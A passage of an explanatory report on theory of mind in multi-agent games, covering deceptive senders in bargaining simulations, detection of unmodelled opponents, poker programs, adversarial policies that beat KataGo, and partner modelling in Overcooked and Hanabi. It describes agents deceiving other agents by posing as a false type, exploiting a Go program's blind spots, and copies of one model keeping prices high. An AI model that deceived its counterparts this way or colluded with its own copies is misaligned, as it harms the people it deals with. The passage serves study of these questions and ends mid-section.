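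The order-0 receiver knows of two kinds of sender, neither of which models the receiver. A random sender is equally likely to make any offer. A reactive sender opens with an offer near zero, raises it after a refusal and lowers it after an acceptance, and always keeps at least a threshold share of 0.1 or 0.5 for itself. The receiver can usually identify the kind of sender from the first offer. It then refuses a reactive sender's offers until they stop improving, but accepts a random sender's offers because refusing would not change the next one.

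A sender of order 1 exploits this by posing as random. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a reactive sender would hardly ever make, and then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver keeps believing that the sender is random, since a random sender is as likely to produce that sequence as any other. On average, a sender with a threshold of 0.1 kept 40% more than the receiver expected, and one with a threshold of 0.5 kept 70% more. The receiver calculated correctly, but the sender's true type was missing from its list of possible types. The paper-thrower in the rock-paper-scissors example was missing from the list too, but here the sender chose its behaviour to match a wrong type on the list.

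Alon and colleagues define deception by four conditions. The deceiver expects to gain from it, the victim thinks a false type is more likely than the true one, this false belief leads the victim to a worse choice, and the deceiver reasons at a higher order than the victim, who therefore can't recognise the deception. The first three conditions fit this report's definition of manipulation well. The fourth seems too restrictive, because it would exclude a successful bluff between two equally skilled poker players.

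An order-2 receiver recognizes the sender's deception and responds by deceiving the sender. In simulations from *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024), a receiver that would accept any offer behaved like one that would refuse anything below 0.35. The order-1 sender believed it, and a sender with the higher threshold improved its offers.

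### Misreading a simple partner

The 2024 study also paired the order-2 receiver with the simple senders. This receiver assumes that the sender is either truly random or an order-1 strategist that may pretend to be random. It needed about five rounds on average to identify a truly random sender, compared with two for the order-0 receiver. The researchers ran each pairing 20 times with different random starting points.

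The receiver lost more with the reactive sender, which was not on its list of possible senders. A strategist posing as random would not open with such low offers, so the receiver concluded that the sender was really random and accepted most of its offers. A reactive sender improves its offers only after a refusal, so the offers stayed low, and the receiver never saw the evidence that would have corrected its belief. The shallower order-0 receiver, which refused low offers, would have earned more.

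Alon and colleagues propose this as a mechanism for paranoia: a person who applies strategic reasoning to simple behaviour finds intentions that aren't there. The receiver's slowness to recognise the random sender fits that description. The larger loss fits it less well, because there the receiver ends up too compliant, believing that its partner has no intentions at all. The study did not test people, but it outlines an experiment that could.

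The result also depends on how noisy the agents' choices are. With much noisier choices, the order-2 receiver took a random sender for a strategist making unintended errors, instead of suspecting a deliberate disguise. The result depends too on a strict rule that each agent considers only opponents exactly one order below it, plus the random type. This rule is also why the order-2 hider lost to the order-0 seeker. An agent with some belief in every lower order could learn from a simple partner's behaviour that the partner was simple, but it would have to solve more models.

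### Detecting an opponent outside the model

A shallow agent can't work out what a deeper one is planning, but it can notice that its predictions are failing. The Aleph-IPOMDP, which first appeared in the 2024 version of *ℵ-IPOMDP* by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, is based on this idea. The Hebrew letter aleph (ℵ) stands for the types of opponent missing from an agent's list. After each round, the agent runs two checks on every type on the list.

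The first check is whether the opponent's behaviour is typical of that type. In the ultimatum game, the receiver simulates many sequences of offers that the type might have made and compresses each with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones, so a long run of identical low offers stands out from truly random offers. The second check compares the receiver's total reward so far with the totals it would expect from that type. If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game.

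If every type fails, the agent stops planning with its beliefs and switches to a defensive policy. In the ultimatum game, the receiver then refuses all further offers, so both sides get nothing. This policy is meant to deter the sender. A sender that reasons more deeply can simulate the receiver and foresee the refusal, so it has a reason to avoid triggering it.

With one setting of the checks, the ratio of the sender's reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The sender still posed as random, but to do so it had to vary its offers and pay more. This reduced exploitation, though a smaller ratio doesn't mean that the receiver earned more. Against the sender with the lower threshold, some settings cut the receiver's own reward by more than half compared with the game without the checks, because the threat took effect and ended the bargaining.

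The checks can also flag honest partners. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of strictness for the two checks, and the strict ones flagged senders that really were random. A random sender doesn't respond to refusals, so the receiver lost the remaining offers and gained nothing by refusing them. No combination was best against all the senders. The receiver can adjust the checks to avoid false alarms with the types it knows, but it can't measure how many deceptions they would miss because it has no model of the deceiver.

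The method also worked in a zero-sum game. One of two payoff tables is picked at random and used for 12 rounds. The row player sometimes knows which table it is, while the column player has to infer it from the row player's moves. The table entries are the row player's points.

| Row player's choice | Table 1: left, middle, right | Table 2: left, middle, right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 0, 2 | 0, 4, −2 |
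| Bottom | 4, 0, −2 | 0, 4, 2 |

If Table 1 applies, an informed row player without a model of its opponent plays top. An order-0 column player infers from this that Table 1 applies and picks the middle, where neither side scores. A row player of order 1 plays bottom instead, as if Table 2 applied. The column player then picks left and loses 4 points. The players' rewards differed by 7 points on average in this pairing. A column player of order 2 recognizes the bluff and picks right, so the deceiver loses 2 points a round by playing bottom.

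With the Aleph checks, the order-1 row player noticed that no order-0 opponent would behave this way. It switched to the move with the best worst-case payoff, which in Table 1 is top, the honest move. The order-2 column player then went back to the middle, and both scored zero. The checks protected the row player, itself a deceiver, from a better deceiver, and led to honest play.

### Does theory of mind favour the defender?

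Better theory of mind will arguably help defenders more than attackers. A defender only has to recognise a pattern of hostile intent, which looks easier than sustaining a deception and adapting it as the victim responds. If so, agents should become safer to deal with as they get better at modelling each other.

The results from Alon's buyer and seller game partly support this. One further order of reasoning let the seller stop most of the buyer's deception, and the buyer gained very little from the next order. The Aleph-IPOMDP also supports it, since an agent can detect that something is wrong without understanding the other agent's plan.

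The ultimatum game is evidence that modelling an opponent does not reliably protect an agent from deception. The order-0 receiver could recognise the types it knew within a couple of rounds, and the sender used that inference to mislead it. Improving both agents by one order would still leave the attacker one order ahead. The attacker can also simulate the detector and stay just inside its limits, as the sender did when it varied its offers. The defences also did harm when nobody was attacking. The sceptical seller ignores an honest buyer's choice of a nearby apple, and a strict receiver refuses a random sender's good offers.

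In these games, theory of mind gives the advantage to whichever side reasons exactly one order deeper than the other, and that may be either side. The Aleph checks can limit the damage to the shallower side through a credible threat to walk away, so they give less protection to an agent that can't walk away or would lose much more than its opponent by doing so.

### Agents that predict themselves

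However many orders of nested reasoning an agent uses, an opponent can use one more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, drops these orders and defines an embedded agent, which has beliefs about whole universes that each contain the agent itself and everyone else. Standard theory instead treats an agent's policy as something outside the world that the agent predicts. The embedded agent predicts its own future actions in the same way as its observations, and chooses its actions by planning with those predictions.

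For such predictions to become accurate, the agent must start with a nonzero probability for the universe it is in. This condition is called a grain of truth. Bayesian updating multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. The order-0 receiver lacked a grain of truth because its hypotheses did not include a strategic sender.

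The condition is hard to meet when agents model each other, because each agent's list has to include universes with another agent as complex as itself, whose own list includes the first agent. For example, AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives simpler ones more weight. But no program can compute AIXI, so its list leaves out any environment that contains a second AIXI.

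The proposed solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the same oracle. If a question would lead to a contradiction, the oracle may answer at random. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with such an oracle can consider all computable universes, as well as universes that contain agents like themselves, and still have a grain of truth.

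They describe the result as infinite-order theory of mind. The agents' predictions are consistent with each other, so adding another layer of reasoning would change nothing. The agents make these predictions without working through an endless series of layers. In hide-and-seek, for example, if each player expects the other to toss a coin, and each does, both predictions are right and neither player gains by thinking about the other's thinking.

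Self-prediction can also change what an agent chooses. Suppose two copies of the same program play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. A conventional agent treats its partner's choice as fixed and defects, because defecting is better against either choice. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about what a similar program will do. If it is certain that the copy will match it, it expects to lose 1 point by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so it cooperates. With these payoffs, cooperating is better if the agent puts the chance of a match above about 71%.

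Philosophers disagree about whether such reasoning is rational, since an agent's choice doesn't cause its copy to do anything. The question matters somewhat in practice because developers often deploy many agents built on the same base model. The reasoning can also harm buyers, since it leads two copies that are competing sellers to keep prices high.

No real computer can run an agent with a reflective oracle, and Meulemans and colleagues offer theirs as an ideal to measure practical systems against. Their convergence result guarantees only that each agent ends up doing nearly the best it can by its own beliefs, which may still be wrong about actions it never tries. The order-2 receiver that never refused an offer was stuck with such a mistake. Above all, the theory gives every agent the same unlimited power to model the others, whereas the deceptions in Alon's games all began with one agent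 able to model more than its partner could.

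## Poker and Go programs: ignoring the opponent's habits, and exploiting them

A hider who tosses a coin escapes half the time, however deeply the seeker reasons. The strongest poker programs apply the same idea on a much larger scale by approximating a Nash equilibrium, and they don't try to learn their opponents' habits. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker*, point out that every program then superhuman at a two-player zero-sum game, including those for chess, Go and two-player poker, was designed to approximate an equilibrium.

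In rock-paper-scissors, equilibrium play only breaks even. Poker has many more ways to make a mistake, and an equilibrium player profits from an opponent's mistakes without having to notice them.

### Why a poker program needs beliefs

A chess program searches some moves ahead and then scores the positions it reaches. This works because a chess position has a single value under good play, which isn't true in poker. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double whenever either player throws scissors. The equilibrium is to throw rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does this, all three moves earn zero on average, so a program that searches one move ahead scores them equally and has no basis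 for throwing scissors half as often as rock. But the value of throwing rock depends on how often the program throws it, because if it always threw rock, the opponent could switch to paper and win every round.

Their program, ReBeL, deals with this by searching over public belief states. A public belief state consists of everything all the players have seen, plus a probability distribution over each player's hidden cards. Brown and colleagues explain it with an imaginary game in which two players each receive one of 52 cards, but only a referee may look at them. On their turn, players announce how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the card the player actually holds. Everyone hears the announcements, so everyone can calculate the same beliefs about both hands. The state includes 104 probabilities,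 one per card per player, and a move consists of 156, one for each of the three actions with each card. This game is strategically identical to the original if the players know each other's policies, but it has no private information, so a program can search it much as it would search chess.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example with three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player receives one, and the first player may bet or check (pass without betting). Suppose the first player is known to bet every time with the king, never with the queen and a third of the time with the jack. The table shows how beliefs about the first player's card change when the first player checks.

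| Card | Chance of a check with this card | Belief that the first player holds it | Belief that the second player holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 2/3 | 33% → 40% | 33% → 30% |
| Queen | 1 | 33% → 60% | 33% → 20% |
| King | 0 | 33% → 0% | 33% → 50% |

Someone who has seen only the public play also changes their beliefs about the second player's card, even though that player has done nothing, because the two players can't hold the same card. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains that a network needs the probability distributions over both players' cards to estimate the value of a position. The word "check" alone doesn't determine a value, and a network that also saw a player's real card would be evaluating a position to which the opponent could not respond.

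ReBeL learns these values through self-play. From the current public belief state, it searches a few actions ahead and uses its value network to score the states where the search stops. It then looks for an equilibrium in that part of the game, usually by counterfactual regret minimisation. This method starts with a random policy and repeatedly calculates how much better each alternative action would have done against the current policies. It adds the differences to a running total, called regret, and chooses actions with high regret more often in the next iteration. In two-player zero-sum games, the average policy over all iterations approaches an equilibrium. ReBeL adds the resulting values to the network's training data and repeats the process from a later belief state.

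### Playing against an unknown policy

In self-play, ReBeL has access to both players' policies and can calculate the beliefs exactly. It can't do this against a person, and it doesn't estimate that person's policy. Instead, it assumes the person plays as its own search would in their place.

Playing a best response to that assumed policy would leave ReBeL open to exploitation. In the game with doubled stakes, the search might estimate the opponent's policy as 40.01% rock, 39.99% paper and 20% scissors. Throwing paper every time is a best response to this tiny imbalance, but an opponent who expected it could win by throwing scissors. ReBeL avoids the problem by picking a random iteration of its search and assuming that everyone follows the policies from that iteration. It may always throw rock in one game and paper in another, but its choices average out to roughly the equilibrium. Brown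 and colleagues prove that this holds in any two-player zero-sum game if the value network is accurate.

ReBeL played 7,500 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against Dong Kim, a leading professional. It won an average of 16.5 big blinds per hundred hands, with a standard deviation of 6.9 (the big blind is a compulsory opening bet). ReBeL also beat a program that searches for weaknesses in its opponent's play, although that program could choose from only a few bet sizes and had to call throughout the first two betting rounds.

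### Pluribus and its four continuations

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm had introduced a year earlier, plays six-player poker, where an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees anything. They illustrate this with a game in which several players each pick a spot on a ring and try to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but if each player works out a different one, their spots are unlikely to be evenly spaced. Brown and Sandholm therefore set a practical goal of consistently beating the best human players.

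Pluribus first computed a policy for the whole game, called the blueprint, by playing against copies of itself using a form of counterfactual regret minimisation. This took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing. The blueprint is coarse because it treats similar hands as identical and considers only a few bet sizes. After the first betting round, Pluribus searches for a better policy for the current situation.

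Evaluating belief states as ReBeL does takes a great deal of computation when there are more players. Pluribus instead lets every player in its search, including itself, choose among four ways to continue beyond the point where the search stops. These are the blueprint and three versions of it, one that folds more often, one that calls more often and one that raises more often. Bluffing with every weak hand might look profitable against players who stick to the blueprint, but in the search they can switch to calling more often, and the bluffs then lose money. The search therefore favours balanced policies that do reasonably well against all four continuations. Pluribus also computes what it would do with every hand it could hold before it plays the real one, because the other players would learn to fold if it bet only with its best hands.

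Pluribus uses these continuations to model what opponents could do, and it never updates that model based on how they have played. The professionals, however, could study Pluribus. In one experiment, five players from a pool of 13 played with one copy of Pluribus each day for 12 days, and every player kept the same alias so that the others could track their habits. Over 10,000 hands, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In another experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won by an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. The copies could not deliberately collude against the human because none of them had information about who its opponents were.

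These results show that a program can beat experts without modeling them as individuals, but they don't rule out that someone could exploit it. Ten thousand hands is a short time to find a subtle weakness. Brown and Sandholm note that programs had beaten top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, but people learned to beat those programs after more experience playing against them.

### What it costs to exploit a habit

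An equilibrium player gives up some profit by ignoring its opponent's habits. Suppose an opponent in ordinary rock-paper-scissors throws rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. An agent that always throws paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, so it earns an average of 0.1 points a round. If the opponent switches to scissors, the agent loses 1 point a round, so one round wipes out the average profit from ten earlier ones.

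The agent can limit its risk by exploiting the habit less. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) proposes considering only policies whose worst-case result is at most a set amount, ε, below a safe value, and choosing the one that does best against the opponent model. The last of the four policies in the table is the best available when ε is 0.1 points a round.

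| Policy | Average if the model is right | Average against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| A third each (equilibrium) | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | 0.1 | −1 |
| Paper in a tenth of rounds, otherwise a third each | 0.01 | −0.1 |
| Rock 33.3%, paper 43.3%, scissors 23.3% | 0.02 | −0.1 |

The last policy carries the same risk as the one before it but earns twice as much, because it also throws scissors less often, and scissors does badly against this opponent.

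A stricter standard is safe exploitation, which Jeary and Turrini (2023) define in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* as exploiting an opponent while guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. This is impossible in rock-paper-scissors, because an agent takes a risk whenever it stops playing each move a third of the time, and playing equal thirds never earns anything to cover a loss. It would be possible if the game had a fourth move that lost to all the others. If the opponent threw that move once, an agent playing equal thirds would gain a point whatever it threw. It could then risk that point by throwing paper in a later round, and at worst it would be back where it started. The agent must not risk points it won by luck, because it would sometimes lose them to a clever opponent while its unlucky losses remained, leaving it below zero on average.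 Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm developed a method of this general kind in 2015, using what *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes as an explicit safety allowance.

Nobody knows an exact equilibrium for the largest versions of poker, so the value of the game can't serve as the minimum there. Jeary and Turrini replace it with the worst result that the agent's own starting policy could suffer. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) expresses a similar guarantee as a condition on every policy x that the agent may use:

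W(x) ≥ v_ref − ρ

Here W(x) is the policy's average result against the worst opponent, v_ref is what the starting policy guarantees, and ρ is the agreed risk. If the opponent model is wrong, the agent may earn less from exploitation, but its expected result doesn't fall below v_ref − ρ. This risk is allowed for each policy, so an agent that kept using a bad model could lose up to ρ again in every game. Calculating W(x) requires finding the worst opponent, which *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* does exactly, but only in games small enough to solve.

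### The Go program that lost to a weak player

KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human. It learned by playing itself, and by 2022 its network had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically to beat it. They assumed this opponent could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see inside it.

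Their method depends on changing how the search chooses the opponent's moves. Before each move, KataGo explores a tree of possible continuations, using its own network to suggest moves for both sides. This is sensible in self-play, where the opponent is also KataGo. The adversary uses its own network for its own moves in the tree, but samples KataGo's moves from KataGo's network. It therefore looks for moves that work against KataGo in particular, including moves that a good player would easily punish. The adversary trained against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weaker versions and moving on to stronger ones that searched more.

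The first adversary exploited a loophole in the scoring rules used to train KataGo. It got the program to pass too early and won 99.9% of games against a version that did no search. Wang and colleagues then restricted when KataGo could pass, and this adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They trained another adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Researchers call this a cyclic attack. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program running without search.

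Search helped KataGo, but not enough. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of steps KataGo takes through the tree before each move. KataGo is already superhuman with a few thousand visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 10 million visits, KataGo would need more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

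The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. It can beat KataGo because it has learned to reach a kind of position that KataGo misjudges. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The only type of opponent KataGo faced during self-play was itself, which misjudged these positions too and had no incentive to aim for them.

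In one test, the adversary won far more often when it modeled its opponent more accurately. Against KataGo searching with only eight visits a move, the pass-tricking adversary won 15% of games when it simulated KataGo's network alone and 88% when it also simulated KataGo's search. The cyclic adversary didn't need the fuller simulation against versions of KataGo with up to 128 visits. When it played other programs but still simulated KataGo in its search, it did much worse, beating Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%.

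The accurate model was important for finding the weakness, but a person who has learned the attack can exploit it without any simulation. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a head start that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

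### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions that arise in the cyclic attack. By May 2023, the original adversary was winning fewer than one game in 50 when KataGo used 32 visits a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and its win rate recovered.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. First, they spent nine rounds alternating between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. Second, they built a Go program with a vision transformer, because KataGo's developer suspected that KataGo's usual type of network judged large groups of stones by looking at small areas. New adversaries beat all three defences.

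| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, by a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
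| KataGo after nine rounds | The same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it needs to take one back but can't, because a rule forbids repeating positions. All the other attacks in the table use the ring but vary its size or the stones inside it. Human players find these variations about equally easy to handle, but a network that had learned to stop one often failed against another.

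The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained adversary in the table wins only 4% of games when KataGo uses 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary won 97% against the undefended program at that setting. But a defender has to anticipate every variation of an attack, because an attacker can win with any one that it missed. During the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them, which limited how many attacks KataGo could train on. Since changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. They suggest training against a wider range of opponents, or updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. Every adversary in these experiments trained against a fixed program, an advantage that such updates would remove.

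### Ordinary strength and known weaknesses in 2026

The newest network in Tseng and colleagues' tests dates from May 2024, so their win rates don't measure how easy current versions are to beat. Human players still report success with similar methods. In an August 2026 livestream, former world number one Ke Jie said that people can beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He said that messy moves that drag the program along can work even when it starts with nine extra stones. Ke, who lost 3–0 to the Go program AlphaGo in 2017, also expected that this method would have beaten AlphaGo, but nobody has tested that.

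A month earlier, KataGo had lost a series to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called him the first human to achieve this. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin started each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. In the second game, he chose an opening that quickly filled up the board and then protected his lead. Shin played ordinary Go extremely well and needed a two-stone advantage to win, whereas Pelrine could give KataGo nine stones and still beat it.

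An exact equilibrium policy for Go would be safe even from an opponent that could simulate it perfectly. Self-play can approach such a policy in theory, but KataGo shows that a program can become superhuman long before its policy is close to equilibrium. Its wins over strong players were almost no evidence of how it would do against an agent with an accurate model of it. The same doubt applies to the poker programs. Counterfactual regret minimisation gives ReBeL a better theoretical foundation than KataGo has, but Brown and colleagues measured its exploitability only in smaller games, and Pluribus has no such guarantee in six-player games. The professionals who lost to these programs had to infer their habits from the hands they played, and could not check what either program would do in positions of their choosing.

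## Overcooked and Hanabi: modelling a partner in order to cooperate

An equilibrium poker program can ignore who its opponent is, because the opponent's mistakes add to its winnings. In a cooperative game the players share one reward, so either player's mistake hurts both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small games. In the competitive game, the program picks a move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative game, it picks the move that leads to 8 points if the human plays perfectly, but it gets 1 when the human doesn't.

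Agents trained through self-play are especially prone to this, because they learn to rely on a partner that does exactly what they would do in the same position.

### Cooks who expect a copy of themselves

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and deliver it for 20 points, as often as they can in 400 steps. Their version has five kitchens, including one where the cooks constantly get in each other's way and another where neither can make soup alone.

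The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained two networks to imitate them, each on half of the recordings. One network served as a partner model during training, and the other stood in for a human in the tests. Agents trained by self-play, or in a population of other learning agents, scored very well among themselves, but when paired with the stand-in human, they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. An agent trained with the partner model did much better.

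Sixty people then each played with one type of agent. The agent with the human partner model outscored both others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. The gap was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people worked out the agents' habits and adjusted, which the stand-in could not do. In a kitchen with two pots, for example, the self-play agent used only one, and waited for the person to serve soup from it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents acted as if everyone would circulate in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

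Carroll and colleagues think it unlikely that the imitation network helped only because its erratic play prepared the agent for more situations, whether or not it resembled a person. They point out that a planning program, which can handle any situation, showed the same weakness when it assumed an optimal partner. The planner's results also suggest that a partner model may have to match the partner closely. The planner did well when its model was the exact network it was playing with, but it got stuck in loops when its model was the other imitation network, trained on different recordings of the same game.

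### Hanabi and private codes

Recording people in every new task is expensive, so researchers have also looked for training methods that need no data about future partners. In zero-shot coordination, an agent must cooperate well at its first meeting with a partner it has not trained with. The standard test is the card game Hanabi.

The Hanabi deck has five colours, each with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so they can see their partner's cards but not their own. Together, the players try to build a stack in each colour from 1 up to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or spends one of eight hint tokens. A hint names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. The game ends when the players have played three cards that don't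 fit on a stack.

Hints are scarce, so players benefit from using them to convey more than their literal meaning. Agents in self-play invent codes for this, and each training run produces a different code. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) examined 12 agents trained by the same self-play method, with different random starting points or slightly different networks. In one mismatched pair, an agent named a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took it as an instruction to play the second. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 when paired with one another.

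### Other-play: removing arbitrary choices

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together through self-play settle on one of the nine, because they can agree on any of them during training. Strangers can't agree on which, so if both pick at random from the nine, they match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They do much better with the 0.9 lever, which is the only one they can both identify from the rules.

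Other-play gets agents to find such choices by changing what they maximise in training:

best policy = the π that maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ

J is the score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy, and each φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable, so there are 120 relabellings. Each agent receives its own random relabelling at the start of each training game. One agent may name red while the other hears blue, although the hint still points to the same cards. A code in which red means "play your newest card" therefore fails, because the partner is equally likely to hear any colour. A hint that shows which cards share a colour still works.

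The researchers also tried an extra training task, in which agents had to predict whether each of their own cards was playable.

| Training method | Score with itself | Score with others trained the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction alone helped slightly more than other-play alone, perhaps because it encourages agents to act on what they know about their cards. In a small test with 20 members of a board game club, people averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. They did better with the other-play agent on 15 of the 20 deals and worse on three. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so a good cross-play score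 within one family of agents is fairly weak evidence of how well they will do with people.

Other-play removes only the codes that depend on telling interchangeable things apart, such as Hanabi's colours. The code "any colour hint means play your fifth card" treats all colours alike, so it survives, and one of the agents learned it. Codes based on numbers survive too, because numbers aren't interchangeable: 1s have to be played first. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), other-play agents tend to name the number of a playable card, and the partner often plays it without knowing its colour. People can learn that convention easily, but an agent that relies on it will misread a partner who hints by colour.

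### Off-belief learning: what does "green" mean?

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to control how much an agent reads into a hint. Suppose that on the first turn of a game, when only 1s can be played, the partner tells the agent that one of its cards is green. The agent sees no green cards in the partner's hand, so its card could be any of the ten green cards, three of which are 1s. If the hint means only that the card is green, playing it succeeds 30% of the time. If the partner follows a code of naming colours only for playable cards, playing it always succeeds.

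A level-1 agent in off-belief learning interprets all past moves as if a partner had chosen them at random. A random partner would have been equally likely to name green whatever the card's number was, so the agent's belief stays at 30% and it should wait for a second hint that names the number. The poker program ReBeL, by contrast, assumes that an unknown player reasons as it does.

A level-2 agent interprets past moves as if a level-1 agent had made them. Level-1 agents choose hints to be useful, so their choice of hint is informative. For example, if a level-1 partner would name green 60% of the time when the card is a 1 and 20% of the time otherwise, a green hint raises the chance that the card is a 1 from 30% to 0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 56%. A level-3 agent interprets past moves as if a level-2 agent had made them, and so on.

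The agent makes this assumption only about the past. It expects both players to follow the policy it is now learning, π₁, from this point on:

value of a situation = average of V(true state) when both players follow π₁, over the true states that would be likely if π₀ had made all past moves

π₀ is the fixed policy, such as random play, that the agent uses to interpret past moves. In training, the program takes a position from a real game and replaces the agent's hidden hand with one drawn from a network that has learned which hands are likely under π₀. It tries the agent's move in this imagined game, simulates the partner's reply under π₁, and uses the result to update the agent's estimate of the move's value.

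This differs from the orders of reasoning in the bargaining games, where an agent assumes that the other player reasons at a lower order throughout. Hu and colleagues show why the difference matters with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which it is. They gain 10 points if Bob is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a lamp without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game with a gain of 1 point. Self-play agents use the lamp as a code, and when the researchers paired agents from different runs, the pairs gained 10 points about half the time and lost 10 the rest. An Alice who expects a random Bob quits, because he would ignore whatever she showed him. With off-belief learning, Alice removes the barrier and every pair gains 5 points.

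Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning has only one solution for a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices, so separate training runs should arrive at the same policy. This guarantee holds only when players take turns. In the game from the first section, where two agents choose A or B at the same time, neither has a past move to reinterpret, so off-belief learning may settle on either choice.

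In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues tested the agents with copies of themselves, agents from other training runs, a bot that hints by colour, and a bot trained to imitate human games. The other-play agents in these tests use a newer network than those in the previous table.

| Agent | Itself | Other runs | Colour-hinting bot | Human-imitating bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
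| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

A pair of level-1 agents can score almost 21 points without any conventions. Agents at higher levels do use conventions, but these develop in much the same way in every run because each level builds on the one below. The conventions still suit some partners better than others. With an other-play bot that hints by number, the score peaked at 15.99 at level 2 and fell to 14.46 at level 4.

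### How much people read into a hint

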